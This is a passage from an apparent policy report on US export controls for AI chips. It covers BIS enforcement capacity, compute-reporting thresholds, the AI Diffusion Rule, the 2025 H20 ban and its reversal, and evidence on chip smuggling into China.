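Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, eight months before the first chip rule. Western-made chips kept turning up in Russian missiles and drones, and BIS put much of its new effort into tracing them. In early 2023, BIS and the Justice Department set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which investigates and prosecutes the theft and illegal export of sensitive technology. By the start of 2025, the strike force had brought 26 criminal cases concerning China, Russia and Iran, or a little over one a month across all kinds of technology, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Enforcement Releases 2024 Year in Review* (2025).

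Matthew Axelrod, who led export enforcement at BIS, told a conference in December 2024 that the agency had reached record numbers of convictions and end-use checks. WorldECR's *Export control enforcement 'transformed' since Ukraine invasion, BIS says* (2024) also quotes him as saying, "Because our resources are limited, it's a zero-sum game." Axelrod named advanced semiconductors among the Strike Force's targets in China, but none of the successes WorldECR describes concerned AI chips. Most involved Russian procurement networks and aircraft linked to Iran and Venezuela.

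An agent tracing drone parts through Turkey has less time to trace servers through Malaysia. The risk to chip smugglers could therefore have fallen even as the total number of cases reached a record, if few of those cases involved AI chips while shipments multiplied.

Nine days after Axelrod's speech, the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a harsher assessment. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) found that the budget for BIS's core work had barely changed since 2010 after adjusting for inflation, while licence applications had risen from about 20,000 in 2012 to more than 40,000 in 2023. BIS had 11 export control officers in nine countries. It sent pairs of agents to countries outside those officers' regions, but could do so only once every two or three years.

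Congress had provided extra money because of the war in Ukraine, and BIS used some of it for more visits to countries from which goods were being diverted to Russia. BIS could not spend that money on countering diversion to China. Language was another constraint. A former official told congressional staff that only one colleague had been proficient in Mandarin.

The staff also asked BIS to demonstrate its computer systems, whose core dated from 2006. Officers could search the licensing database for only one company at a time, and some searches failed if the officer typed "Inc." where the record had "Incorporated". The case-management system could not search the text inside documents. These are serious handicaps for an agency when the people evading its controls register new shell companies every few weeks. In an earlier study by the think tank CSIS, which the staff cite, BIS employees estimated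 that they spent 80 percent of their time looking for data and 20 percent analysing it.

A shortage of money only partly explained BIS's limited enforcement. BIS officials acknowledged that they had never brought a case on the ground that a company was aware of a "high probability" of diversion, although the legal definition of knowledge includes such awareness. Axelrod had announced in January 2024 that larger fines were close, but eleven months later BIS had not announced any. BIS had reviewed the compliance programmes of only four semiconductor-related companies between the start of fiscal year 2022 and May 2024. It told the staff that voluntary cooperation worked better than detailed requirements.

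The Senate inquiry was mainly about Russia and examined AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, not Nvidia. It did not measure how often BIS looked for smuggled AI servers. But BIS used the same officers, databases and budget to enforce the controls on Russia and on AI chips, so the inquiry's findings about capacity apply to both.

Putting Russia first was reasonable given what officials knew in 2023. Russia was firing weapons with American components at Ukrainian cities, while the best available guess was that a few hundred AI chips had leaked to China. But if illegal markets are easiest to suppress while they are small, the choice made later enforcement harder, because BIS had the fewest people to spare in 2023, when the illegal chip market was still small.

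### The Chinese data-centre glut

Chinese demand did not rise steadily. In 2023 and 2024, local governments and investors, many of them new to the business, built hundreds of data centres, expecting companies to rent them to train AI models. By early 2025 many stood empty. Up to 80 percent of new capacity was unused, according to local sources cited in TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*.

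The monthly rent for an eight-chip H100 server fell from around 180,000 yuan to 75,000 yuan ($10,345), according to TechSpot's account of MIT Technology Review's findings. Some owners preferred to leave their data centers idle rather than run them at a loss.

The fall in rents weakened the case for buying smuggled servers to rent out. Someone who paid a reseller $300,000 for an H100 server would have recovered the price in 12 months at the old rent but would need 29 months at the new one, ignoring electricity costs and assuming the server was never idle. Companies that needed computing power for only a few months also had less reason to buy, because they could rent it cheaply. Both changes would reduce demand for smuggled chips without any action by enforcers.

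Some older chips had been cheap to rent earlier. In September 2024, the Financial Times found four small Chinese cloud providers charging about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, while small providers in the United States charged about $10. People in the industry saw this as a sign that smuggled chips were plentiful, according to the repost by Low (2024).

That reading is doubtful. At $6 an hour, a server earns at most about $52,600 a year, and eight A100s at the resellers' price in July 2024 cost $180,000. A provider who paid that price would need more than three years of uninterrupted rental just to recover the cost of the chips. The low rent makes more sense if many of the servers dated from before the ban, when A100s were legal in China and much cheaper, or if their owners could not find enough customers. The low rent shows that computing power was plentiful in China, but not how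 much of it came from smuggled chips.

Despite the glut, a company in Shanghai could be short of suitable chips while thousands sat unused in the west of the country. Developers were moving from training new models to inference, which means running finished models for users. Inference needs data centres close enough to users to respond quickly, but many of the new ones were in remote regions with cheap land and power.

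In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers who could use a strong free model had less reason to train their own, which hurt the data centres built for training. But R1 also increased demand for inference, the running of trained models, because each answer from a reasoning model takes more computation and the model's popularity created many more requests. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the October 2023 rule, suited inference well and remained legal until April 2025, so buyers could meet much of this demand without smuggling.

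Resellers meanwhile moved on to newer products. By March 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by WorldECR (2025), traders in China were selling servers with Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips, brought in through third parties in nearby places, and some promised delivery within six weeks. These sales came only weeks after DeepSeek's release, but they are weak evidence that the release increased smuggling, since a new and faster chip would have found buyers anyway. They do show that a surplus of older servers had not ended demand for the best ones.

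### A plan to license chips worldwide

On 13 January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week in office, BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which tried to deal with diversion by controlling exports to almost every country. Officials would limit how much computing power could accumulate in each country through which chips might pass, rather than only checking whether a buyer was Chinese.

The rule sorted countries into three groups. Companies could continue to supply the United States' closest allies with few restrictions, and China and other arms-embargoed countries stayed under the presumption of denial. Most countries fell in between, in what became known as Tier 2. Each Tier 2 country received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. BIS planned to deduct licensed exports from the allocation and publish the running total, according to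 its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

Large cloud companies could avoid the country caps by becoming *validated end users*, whose data centres BIS approved in advance. They had to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity, personnel and supply chains, and accept reporting duties. Companies from close allies could apply for a universal authorisation. Companies from most other countries could apply for a national one, which gave them a separate allocation in each host country. Large American cloud companies also had to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). Rhodium describes the authorisations as a way to make Tier 2 countries adopt American standards before China could offer them enough chips of its own.

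The plan would have made smuggling harder mainly by preventing a reseller in Malaysia from receiving thousands of H100s without appearing in BIS's accounts. A cap would also have limited the number of chips there that could be diverted. The plan's weakness was its exemption for small orders, which let a buyer in most countries receive up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. That is far more than the shell companies in Grunewald and Aird's first scheme would need. Smugglers could have split their purchases among many such buyers, and BIS would have had to check them with the staff and databases that the Senate investigators had just described.

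Companies had 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to prepare for the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told BIS officials not to enforce it. The administration argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend friendly countries by placing them in a second tier. Exporters could keep sending advanced chips to most buyers in Singapore and Malaysia without a licence until November 2026.

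## Rules for reporting computing power, October 2023 to summer 2026

While BIS was restricting where chips could go, the Biden administration also tried to find out who was using them in large numbers, starting with American companies. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, 13 days after BIS tightened its chip rule.

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require two kinds of report. The first was for developers of "dual-use foundation models", which are large, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. These developers had to report their current and planned training, the results of safety tests, and how they protected their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Separately, anyone who acquired, built or possessed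 a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

Commerce could set its own technical thresholds. Until it did, the order used these:

- For a model, more than 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.
- For a cluster, a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre whose machines exchange data at more than 100 gigabits per second.

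The model threshold measures total operations, while the cluster threshold measures operations per second. A cluster right at the threshold would need 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations at its peak speed. Real training runs are slower, and at a plausible 40 percent of peak it would take 29 days. A cluster half that size could do the same training in 58 days without its owner having to report the hardware, so each duty covered cases the other missed.

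### One survey and a plan for quarterly reports

BIS sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. In a fact sheet that month, the White House highlighted safety test results among the information developers had to report.

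BIS sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop powerful models. A company that owned a huge cluster and only rented it out may not have received it, even though the order covered that company. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing the answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many clusters companies declared or whether anyone left one out.

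In September 2024, BIS proposed replacing the single survey with quarterly reports, due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January (Federal Register, 2024). Each notice had to cover the next six months, so a company planning in April to start a large training run in September would have had to email BIS by 15 April. BIS would then have sent detailed questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company with nothing further to report would still have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

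BIS kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and left biological models to a separate survey, but it changed the definition of a cluster. The machines no longer had to be in a single data centre, so an operator could not avoid reporting by splitting a tightly linked cluster between two buildings. The links between them also had to be faster than 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some clusters with slower networks.

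The proposal covered anyone located in the United States, as well as American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including their foreign branches. It did not cover a Malaysian company running a data centre in Johor. Officials could have learned a good deal from the reports about OpenAI or Microsoft, but very little about the places through which smugglers were sending servers to China.

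BIS took comments until 11 October 2024 and had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The government got answers to its survey but never started the quarterly system.

### How many chips make a reportable cluster

An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second without the sparsity shortcut, which BIS also excluded here. The number needed to reach the cluster threshold is therefore

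10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000.

The chips alone would cost $2.5 billion at the normal price of about $25,000 each. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all large technology companies, exceeded its thresholds in September 2024.

Newer chips reduce the number needed. The speeds below are those on Nvidia's datasheets without sparsity, apart from the last row, which is hypothetical.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Chips needed for 10^20 per second |
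|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 321,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 101,000 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 44,000 |
| A future chip | 5,000 | 20,000 |

An operator that replaced 50,000 H100s with 50,000 B200s would go from half the threshold to 12 percent above it. An operator that also doubled its number of chips to meet strong demand could start at 22 percent of the threshold and still cross it. A fixed threshold therefore covers more operators as demand grows and chips improve, and the agency has more reports to read with the same staff.

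BIS expected to update the thresholds, which could have kept the number of reporting companies small. Raising them makes sense if officials want to watch only the most advanced developers, but even the original threshold was far too high for tracing smuggled chips. The $103 million delivery that a Chinese trader described to the New York Times contained a little over 2,000 chips, about 2 percent of the number needed to reach that threshold.

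The proposal also did not specify the length of the numbers in each operation. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so an operator counting 8-bit operations would reach the threshold with about 51,000 chips. TPP avoids this problem because it multiplies speed by bit length. Measured at 16 bits, the cluster threshold equals 1.6 billion TPP, twice what the Diffusion Rule would later allow most countries to import under licence over three years.

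The threshold was based on capacity rather than use, so a busy data centre and an idle one with the same chips would have been reported as having the same computing power. In a glut like China's in early 2025, such reports would have greatly overstated how much AI work was being done.

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

A Chinese developer could rent a cluster instead of owning one. On 29 January 2024, Commerce published a proposal on cloud providers. Its two main requirements were that American providers identify their foreign customers and report those whose transactions could lead to the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024).

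The U.S. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would require a provider to check a foreign customer's identity before opening an account. The provider would need the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and the internet addresses used for access. It would also have to identify the *beneficial owners*, the people who control the customer or hold at least 25 percent of it. To hide behind a new Singaporean company, a Chinese laboratory would therefore have to lie about who owned it.

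The training reports would have gone further. Within 15 days of learning about a covered transaction, the provider would have to tell Commerce who the customer was, roughly how many operations the training would take, when it would start and finish, and what kind of chip it would use. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have 15 days to report to the provider, which would pass the information on. A provider would have to cut off a reseller that kept breaking these rules.

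Commerce planned to set the technical conditions for these models separately. The interim test in the executive order required both 10^26 operations of training and a cluster that reached the 10^20 threshold. A foreign customer could have rented a data centre with 50,000 H100s and trained a model past 10^26 operations in about two months without meeting the test, because the cluster was too small.

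The duties applied only to American providers and to resellers of their services. A Singaporean company that bought its own Nvidia servers and rented them to a Chinese customer would not have had to report anything.

Violators would have faced civil penalties of $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and up to 20 years in prison if the violation was deliberate. Commerce took comments until 29 April 2024 but had not made the rule final when the order was revoked.

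### Chip accounts under the Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to requiring the reports a smuggling investigator would want, because it covered chips abroad. Companies that BIS approved in advance as validated end users would have had to account for their chips at each facility every 1 February and 1 August. The *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* in the Code of Federal Regulations required these reports to show how many chips of each type a company had bought, transferred and installed. The reports also had to include losses from damage, failure, relocation and resale, which a company might otherwise use to explain missing chips.

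Companies with a universal authorisation also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips from one country to another. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required them to notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a data centre at a new location. All validated end users had to keep records for five years and let BIS audit their records and buildings. The companies would count the chips themselves, while outside assessors would certify the companies' security each year.

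Twice-yearly accounts are slow compared with smuggling. Chips that arrived on 2 February would first appear in the accounts on 1 August, while resellers in China were promising delivery within weeks.

Reporting rules were lighter for other buyers. A seller using the exemption for small orders had to send BIS a certificate from the buyer within 30 days of shipment, and to notify BIS beforehand if the shipment reached 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. If a shell company bought 100 chips a year, BIS would have received a name to investigate, but only after the chips had shipped. The buyer also had to certify that it had not exceeded the annual limit of about 1,700 H100s. No single seller could check this if the buyer used several suppliers, so BIS would have had to add up the certificates. For companies based in close allied countries, sellers had to file a certificate only once the buyer's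 total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

Nobody ever had to file the twice-yearly reports, because BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the rule. The rule was still legally in effect a year later, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, which audits the government for Congress. Commerce had not completed any of the legal steps needed to rescind it. GAO also concluded that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

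BIS formally removed the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, as the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. For the previous 18 months, the regulations had contained one of the world's strictest chip reporting systems, but nobody enforced it.

The day after publishing the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued a separate rule with a customer-vetting form and new reporting requirements, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). This rule was less ambitious than the Diffusion Rule but lasted longer. Under it, chip factories make quarterly reports about some designers, but these reports don't show where a finished server is.

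In early 2026, the Trump administration considered another worldwide system, a draft Commerce Department rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country. Commerce withdrew the draft in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's approach as voluntary oversight, without licences or approval before release. Neither the draft rule nor the order restored a duty to report large clusters.

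### Training thresholds in Europe, California and New York

Other governments have meanwhile made laws that place duties on developers based on the amount of computation used to train their models. None of the three laws below sets up a register of chips or clusters.

| | EU AI Act | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
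| Main report to government | Notice that a model meets the threshold, within two weeks | Serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Serious safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| Who receives it | European Commission | State Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
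| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The European threshold is ten times lower. About 10,000 H100s running for a month at 40 percent of their peak speed would reach it. The law presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", though the developer can argue that it does not. The developer has two weeks to give notice, starting when the model meets the threshold or when the developer knows that it will, so notice may be due before training ends.

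The European duty also applies to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU. A Chinese company releasing a large model there must notify the Commission even if it trained the model in China, which the American proposals of 2024 could not have required. The company must also document the computation and training time it used.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order developers to withdraw them, and impose fines. For the first year of the European duties, it could not fine developers that failed to give notice. Its AI Office had about 125 employees in 2025 for all its work, including research and industrial policy as well as supervision.

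Laws in California and New York mainly address how developers manage severe risks. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties, such as publishing a safety framework. In California, they must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. California's attorney general can sue over violations. New York could not bring cases under its law in 2026 because it had not yet taken effect.

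### Checking what a company reports

A regulator can count chips more easily than it can find out who used them. Suppose a data centre has 12,000 H100s. A Chinese-owned company rents all of them in January and February, and by 31 March a bank and a film studio have taken over the contracts. An inspector who visits that day finds the right number of chips and two customers who raise no concern. With the chips running at 40 percent of peak speed, the Chinese-owned company could have performed about 2.4 × 10^25 operations in its two months, more than twice the European threshold.

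A developer can also split a training run between cloud providers, for example by training a model with one for a month, saving it and continuing with another. If three providers each supply 4 × 10^25 operations, the total passes the threshold of 10^26, but no provider sees a run above it and only the developer knows the total.

Even a single provider may not know whether its customer has crossed a threshold. Its bills show how many chips the customer rented and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the computing done. A customer who rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days could perform at most 1.03 × 10^26 operations at 16 bits, but only 4.1 × 10^25 at 40 percent of peak. The provider would have to ask the customer, who might be running finished models rather than training. Detailed monitoring could show how the chips are used, but customers may not want to be watched that closely.

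An authority can compare reports with three kinds of outside record, each of which leaves something out.

Sales records can show which chips a manufacturer shipped, by serial number, and who first bought them. The records become less useful after a distributor sells the chips to a reseller, which may keep poor records or falsify them.

Customs records show what crossed a border only if the exporter described the shipment honestly, and the defendants in Operation Gatekeeper allegedly did not. The records also do not show whether a server later moved from one Malaysian company to another.

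*Electricity use* is harder to fake. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so each chip accounts for roughly 1.6 kilowatts with cooling. If an operator in Johor claims to have 1,000 chips but has sent 600 to China, its peak demand should be about one megawatt too low. That gap would be obvious in a small building, but in a 50-megawatt data centre it is only 2 percent, which idle servers or cooler weather could explain. Electricity use also doesn't show who the customer is, and newer chips do far more work per kilowatt-hour.

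The Johor example also shows why matching paperwork is weak evidence that chips are still in place. The seller, customs and the operator all report 1,000 chips, yet 600 are gone. The seller and customs recorded only what arrived, and an operator hiding a diversion has good reason to repeat their figure. Power readings or an inspection could reveal that chips are missing. Malaysia's plan to have data centres disclose both GPU imports and power use, mentioned by The Vanguard USA, is therefore more useful than either disclosure alone.

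### Cost, secrecy and legal authority

BIS justified the reporting requirements on defence grounds. It argued that military suppliers were starting to depend on AI, so the government needed to know which companies could build advanced models, whether those models were reliable, and how well the companies protected them from theft. It also wanted warning of models that could help an enemy make weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from AI, supported the proposal in its comment, *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. It also asked that companies report unexpected behaviour by their models within a week, since quarterly reports could arrive long after a dangerous discovery.

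Cost was a weak objection to the quarterly reports. BIS estimated that they would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, which is $1 million at $200 an hour. The chips for one reportable cluster cost $2.5 billion. The cloud proposal would have been a heavier burden because its identity checks applied to foreign accounts of every size, including free trials. Providers would have had to question thousands of harmless customers to find a few large ones, and some of those customers could have moved to non-American providers that asked fewer questions.

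Keeping the data secret was a more serious problem. The quarterly reports would have shown BIS where the largest clusters were, what their owners planned to train in the next six months, and how they guarded their models. A foreign intelligence service would value this information highly. BIS called it "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it, yet its proposal had companies send their first notices by email. The Defense Production Act's confidentiality rules restrict what officials may publish but don't protect the data from hackers.

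Critics also doubted that the president had the power to demand the reports. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, objected that the order stretched the Defense Production Act beyond its text and history. The Act allows the government to collect information for studies of industry's ability to support national defence. A count of large clusters fits that description fairly well, but a permanent duty to hand over safety test results fits less well, because it looks more like supervising a product than studying industrial capacity.

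The cloud proposal had a separate legal basis. President Biden's letter to Congress tied the cloud provisions of Executive Order 14110 to a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015. That emergency is still in force, according to a later White House notice. Commerce based the identity checks on an earlier order, from January 2021, which also remained in force after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Commerce could therefore still revive the checks on who rents American computing power, but it would need a new legal basis for the training reports.

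## The H20 ban and its reversal, 2025

In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. The H20 was the main AI chip Nvidia could still legally sell there. If Chinese companies smuggle because they can't buy good chips legally, smuggling should have risen after the ban and fallen when the administration reversed it in July. Reporters found a large trade in smuggled servers during those three months, but other things changed at the same time.

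### What Chinese buyers lost

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the October 2023 rule. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 15 percent of the H100's speed. This gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which one of the tests for the rule's lower band starts. The lower speed made the H20 a poor chip for training large models. It was still good for inference, because it can read its memory at about 4 terabytes per second, slightly faster than the H100, and a chip running a model has to fetch the model's weights repeatedly as it generates an answer.

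Between the H20's launch in 2024 and the ban, Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth of the chips, which together matched the computing speed of about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That works out to roughly 1.5 million chips at about $12,000 each.

Buyers expected the ban. Liu reports in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025. H20s were scarce by March. A distributor quoted in Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* had tried to buy chips promised earlier, but they had been sold to someone who paid more.

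The US government told Nvidia on 9 April that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, to other countries under US arms embargoes, or to companies based in any of them. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a stock-market filing that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its connection speed or a combination of the two. Officials said they were worried the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The same limits applied to AMD's MI308 (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*).

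In its results for the quarter to 27 April, Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the ban and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship. It expected to lose about $8 billion more in H20 sales the following quarter. By late July, Chinese buyers had therefore missed out on roughly $10.5 billion of H20s.

### What the Financial Times found

On 24 July 2025, the Financial Times reported that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips into China in the three months after the April ban. The newspaper based its report on sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals, but Reuters could not verify the findings (Singh, 2025, *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*). The total is an estimate (Export Compliance Daily, 2025, *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier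 This Year*). Epoch AI converts it to about 24,000 chips with the computing speed of 44,000 H100s.

Distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces were selling H100s, H200s and B200s. The B200, from Nvidia's new Blackwell generation, was the most sought-after. Sellers advertised on social media and offered testing and after-sales support. They charged 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000) for a rack with eight B200s, about 50 percent above the normal price, according to DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*.

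One seller, a company in Anhui called Gate of the Era, reportedly sold nearly $400 million worth with its affiliates from mid-May. At the $489,000 per rack that Quartz gives, that is about 800 racks. Two-fifths of the Financial Times's total depends on the accuracy of this one company's sales figure. Some of the same servers may also appear in the later indictment over Super Micro's shipments, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

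The Financial Times's photographs showed boxes with Supermicro and ASUS logos. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* notes that both companies denied knowing how their products got there and that the newspaper did not accuse them of involvement. Nvidia said it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that building data centres from smuggled parts made no sense without its technical support. That argument is weaker if distributors provide support themselves. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, had already told lawmakers that smuggling was "a fact".

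The smuggled chips could have replaced only part of the computing capacity China lost to the ban. At the average price China had paid for H20s, the missing $10.5 billion would have bought H20s with the combined computing speed of about 128,000 H100s, and the smuggled chips supplied about a third of that. Memory speed matters more for inference, and the smuggled chips' combined memory speed was less than 5 percent of what the missing H20s would have provided, by Nvidia's specifications.

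### Lower prices and a new chip

The price of smuggled chips seems to have gone down, though both the price and the quantity should have gone up if the ban had raised demand for them and nothing else had changed.

In March 2025, a month before the ban, traders in China were asking more than $600,000 for a server with eight Blackwell chips, according to Calcalist's *China’s AI chip gray market threatens US export restrictions*, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms get Blackwell chips by ordering through nearby countries* put the official price of eight such chips at $240,000 to $320,000. The resale price in the Financial Times's report is 18 to 30 percent below the March asking price.

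| | March 2025, before the ban | May to July 2025, during the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Asking price in China, eight Blackwell chips | More than $600,000 | $420,000 to $490,000 |
| Resale premium | Nearly 100 percent | About 50 percent |
| Break-even risk in the earlier model | About 30 percent | 16 percent |

The March price is uncertain. A trader in Shenzhen told the Journal that a customer had put about $3 million in escrow for a dozen Blackwell servers, or about $250,000 per server. That fits an asking price of $600,000 if the money was a deposit. If it was full payment, some buyers were paying far less than the advertised price in early 2025, and the fall in price may not have happened.

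If the price did fall while more servers arrived, the price-and-quantity test points to looser enforcement. But a larger supply of servers would have had the same effect and is the more likely explanation. Blackwell chips were new and scarce in March, when Nvidia's production was sold out until October. Nvidia's worldwide Blackwell revenue grew 17 percent from the quarter ending in April to the quarter ending in July, and it also shipped more H100s and H200s, according to its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). As more servers reached data centres and distributors in Southeast Asia, smugglers had more to buy.

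The timing also suggests that the ban did not cause all of the trade. In March, traders were promising delivery in six weeks, so a buyer who received a server in mid-May could have ordered it in early April, before Nvidia announced the ban. Distributors may have ordered early because they expected the ban, but they would have wanted to sell Nvidia's newest chip even without it.

The B200 was also not a close substitute for the H20. A server distributor quoted in TrendForce's *NVIDIA H20 Sales Restart Sparks Buzz* (2025) was asking 1.25 million yuan, about $175,000, for an H20 server in July. A smuggled B200 server cost 2.4 to 2.8 times as much but had about 15 times the arithmetic speed and roughly twice the memory speed. Companies that wanted to train models already had a strong reason to buy B200s before the H20 was banned, while those that wanted cheap inference would have been reluctant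 to switch and could still find H20s for sale during the ban.

The July price of an H20 server was almost the same as in early March. This suggests inventory in China softened the effect of the ban. However, H20s were already expensive in March, and the distributor quoted the July price just after Nvidia said sales would resume.

The quantity sold is even less certain than the price. The Financial Times estimated sales for three months, but nobody had made the same estimate for the previous three. Its figure of about 24,000 chips doesn't by itself show an increase, since CNAS's central estimate for 2024 comes to about 35,000 smuggled chips per quarter, including undetected ones. Epoch AI's model can't show whether smuggling increased either, because it assumes, to allow for companies like Gate of the Era, that the biggest sellers could sell more chips during the ban.

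Nvidia's sales figures are little help in identifying smuggling. Its revenue from customers invoiced in Singapore rose 80 percent in a year, to $10.1 billion, in the quarter to July, but the company said that more than 99 percent of the data-centre computing revenue billed there came from US-based customers and that the goods almost always went elsewhere (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China*).

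Epoch AI notes that demand on the grey market appeared to fall after the July reversal, which is the best evidence that the ban had an effect. The ban probably pushed some buyers towards smuggled chips, and without it the price might have fallen further. But Blackwell servers would have reached China anyway, and how many fewer there would have been can't be estimated from the available figures.

### Guidance for sellers, but few signs of more inspections

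BIS responded to the growing trade mainly by telling companies what to look out for. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published on 13 May, lists 11 red flags. They include:

- a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or bought far more afterwards;
- a residential delivery address for more chips than one person could use;
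- a company with little or no presence online;
- a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling or space for the servers;
- a cloud provider that cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

The guidance also asked sellers to check when a new customer was founded and who owned it, and to get a written statement from the data centre that would house the servers. It recommended visiting the site or using an independent auditor. It called for extra scrutiny of data centres with at least 10 megawatts of power for these servers, because Chinese developers might use them to train models remotely. Ten megawatts can power about 6,000 H100s, so many of the small companies that supply the resale market would fall well below that threshold.

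The list of red flags created no new licence requirement. It mattered legally because, under the definition of knowledge, a seller that ignored a published red flag would find it harder to claim ignorance later. The list could reach thousands of companies at once, but a smuggler using a real data centre as a front could sign every statement. Traders told the Journal that smugglers were already copying serial numbers from restricted servers onto older machines to get past inspections.

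On the same day, BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule's country caps, so exporters had more warning signs to look for but no limit on how many chips they could ship to Malaysia or Thailand. By July, according to Singh, the Commerce Department was discussing new controls on countries such as Thailand, possibly starting in September.

Other governments took some action. Before the ban, Singapore had arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of AI chips in July, after its imports of advanced GPUs rose by more than 3,400 percent in early 2025, Quartz reports. Legitimate data-centre construction accounts for part of that increase.

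It is hard to tell whether investigators at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also worked harder on AI chips that summer. BIS reports 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal year 2025 without saying how many involved AI chips. Its largest penalty in July, $95 million against Cadence, involved chip-design software. Agents may have been working on cases that the Justice Department announced only later, since investigations can remain secret for a long time. But BIS was losing experienced staff in 2025, and it began hiring more agents and overseas officers only after its enforcement budget rose for fiscal year 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier.

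If smugglers sold servers for $1 billion at a 50 percent markup, they made about $330 million before handling costs, six times the $55 million that CNAS gives as BIS's annual enforcement budget. The profit per server had probably fallen since March, but the total profit could still have grown, and there is no sign that enforcement resources grew before the autumn.

### The reversal and the 15 percent share

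In mid-July, Nvidia said the US government had assured it that H20 licences would be granted. AMD also expected licences for its MI308. The administration kept the licence requirement and changed only how it decided on applications. Nvidia had $4.5 billion worth of H20s in stock and initially planned to sell those rather than make more, according to the Chinese news service cited by TrendForce.

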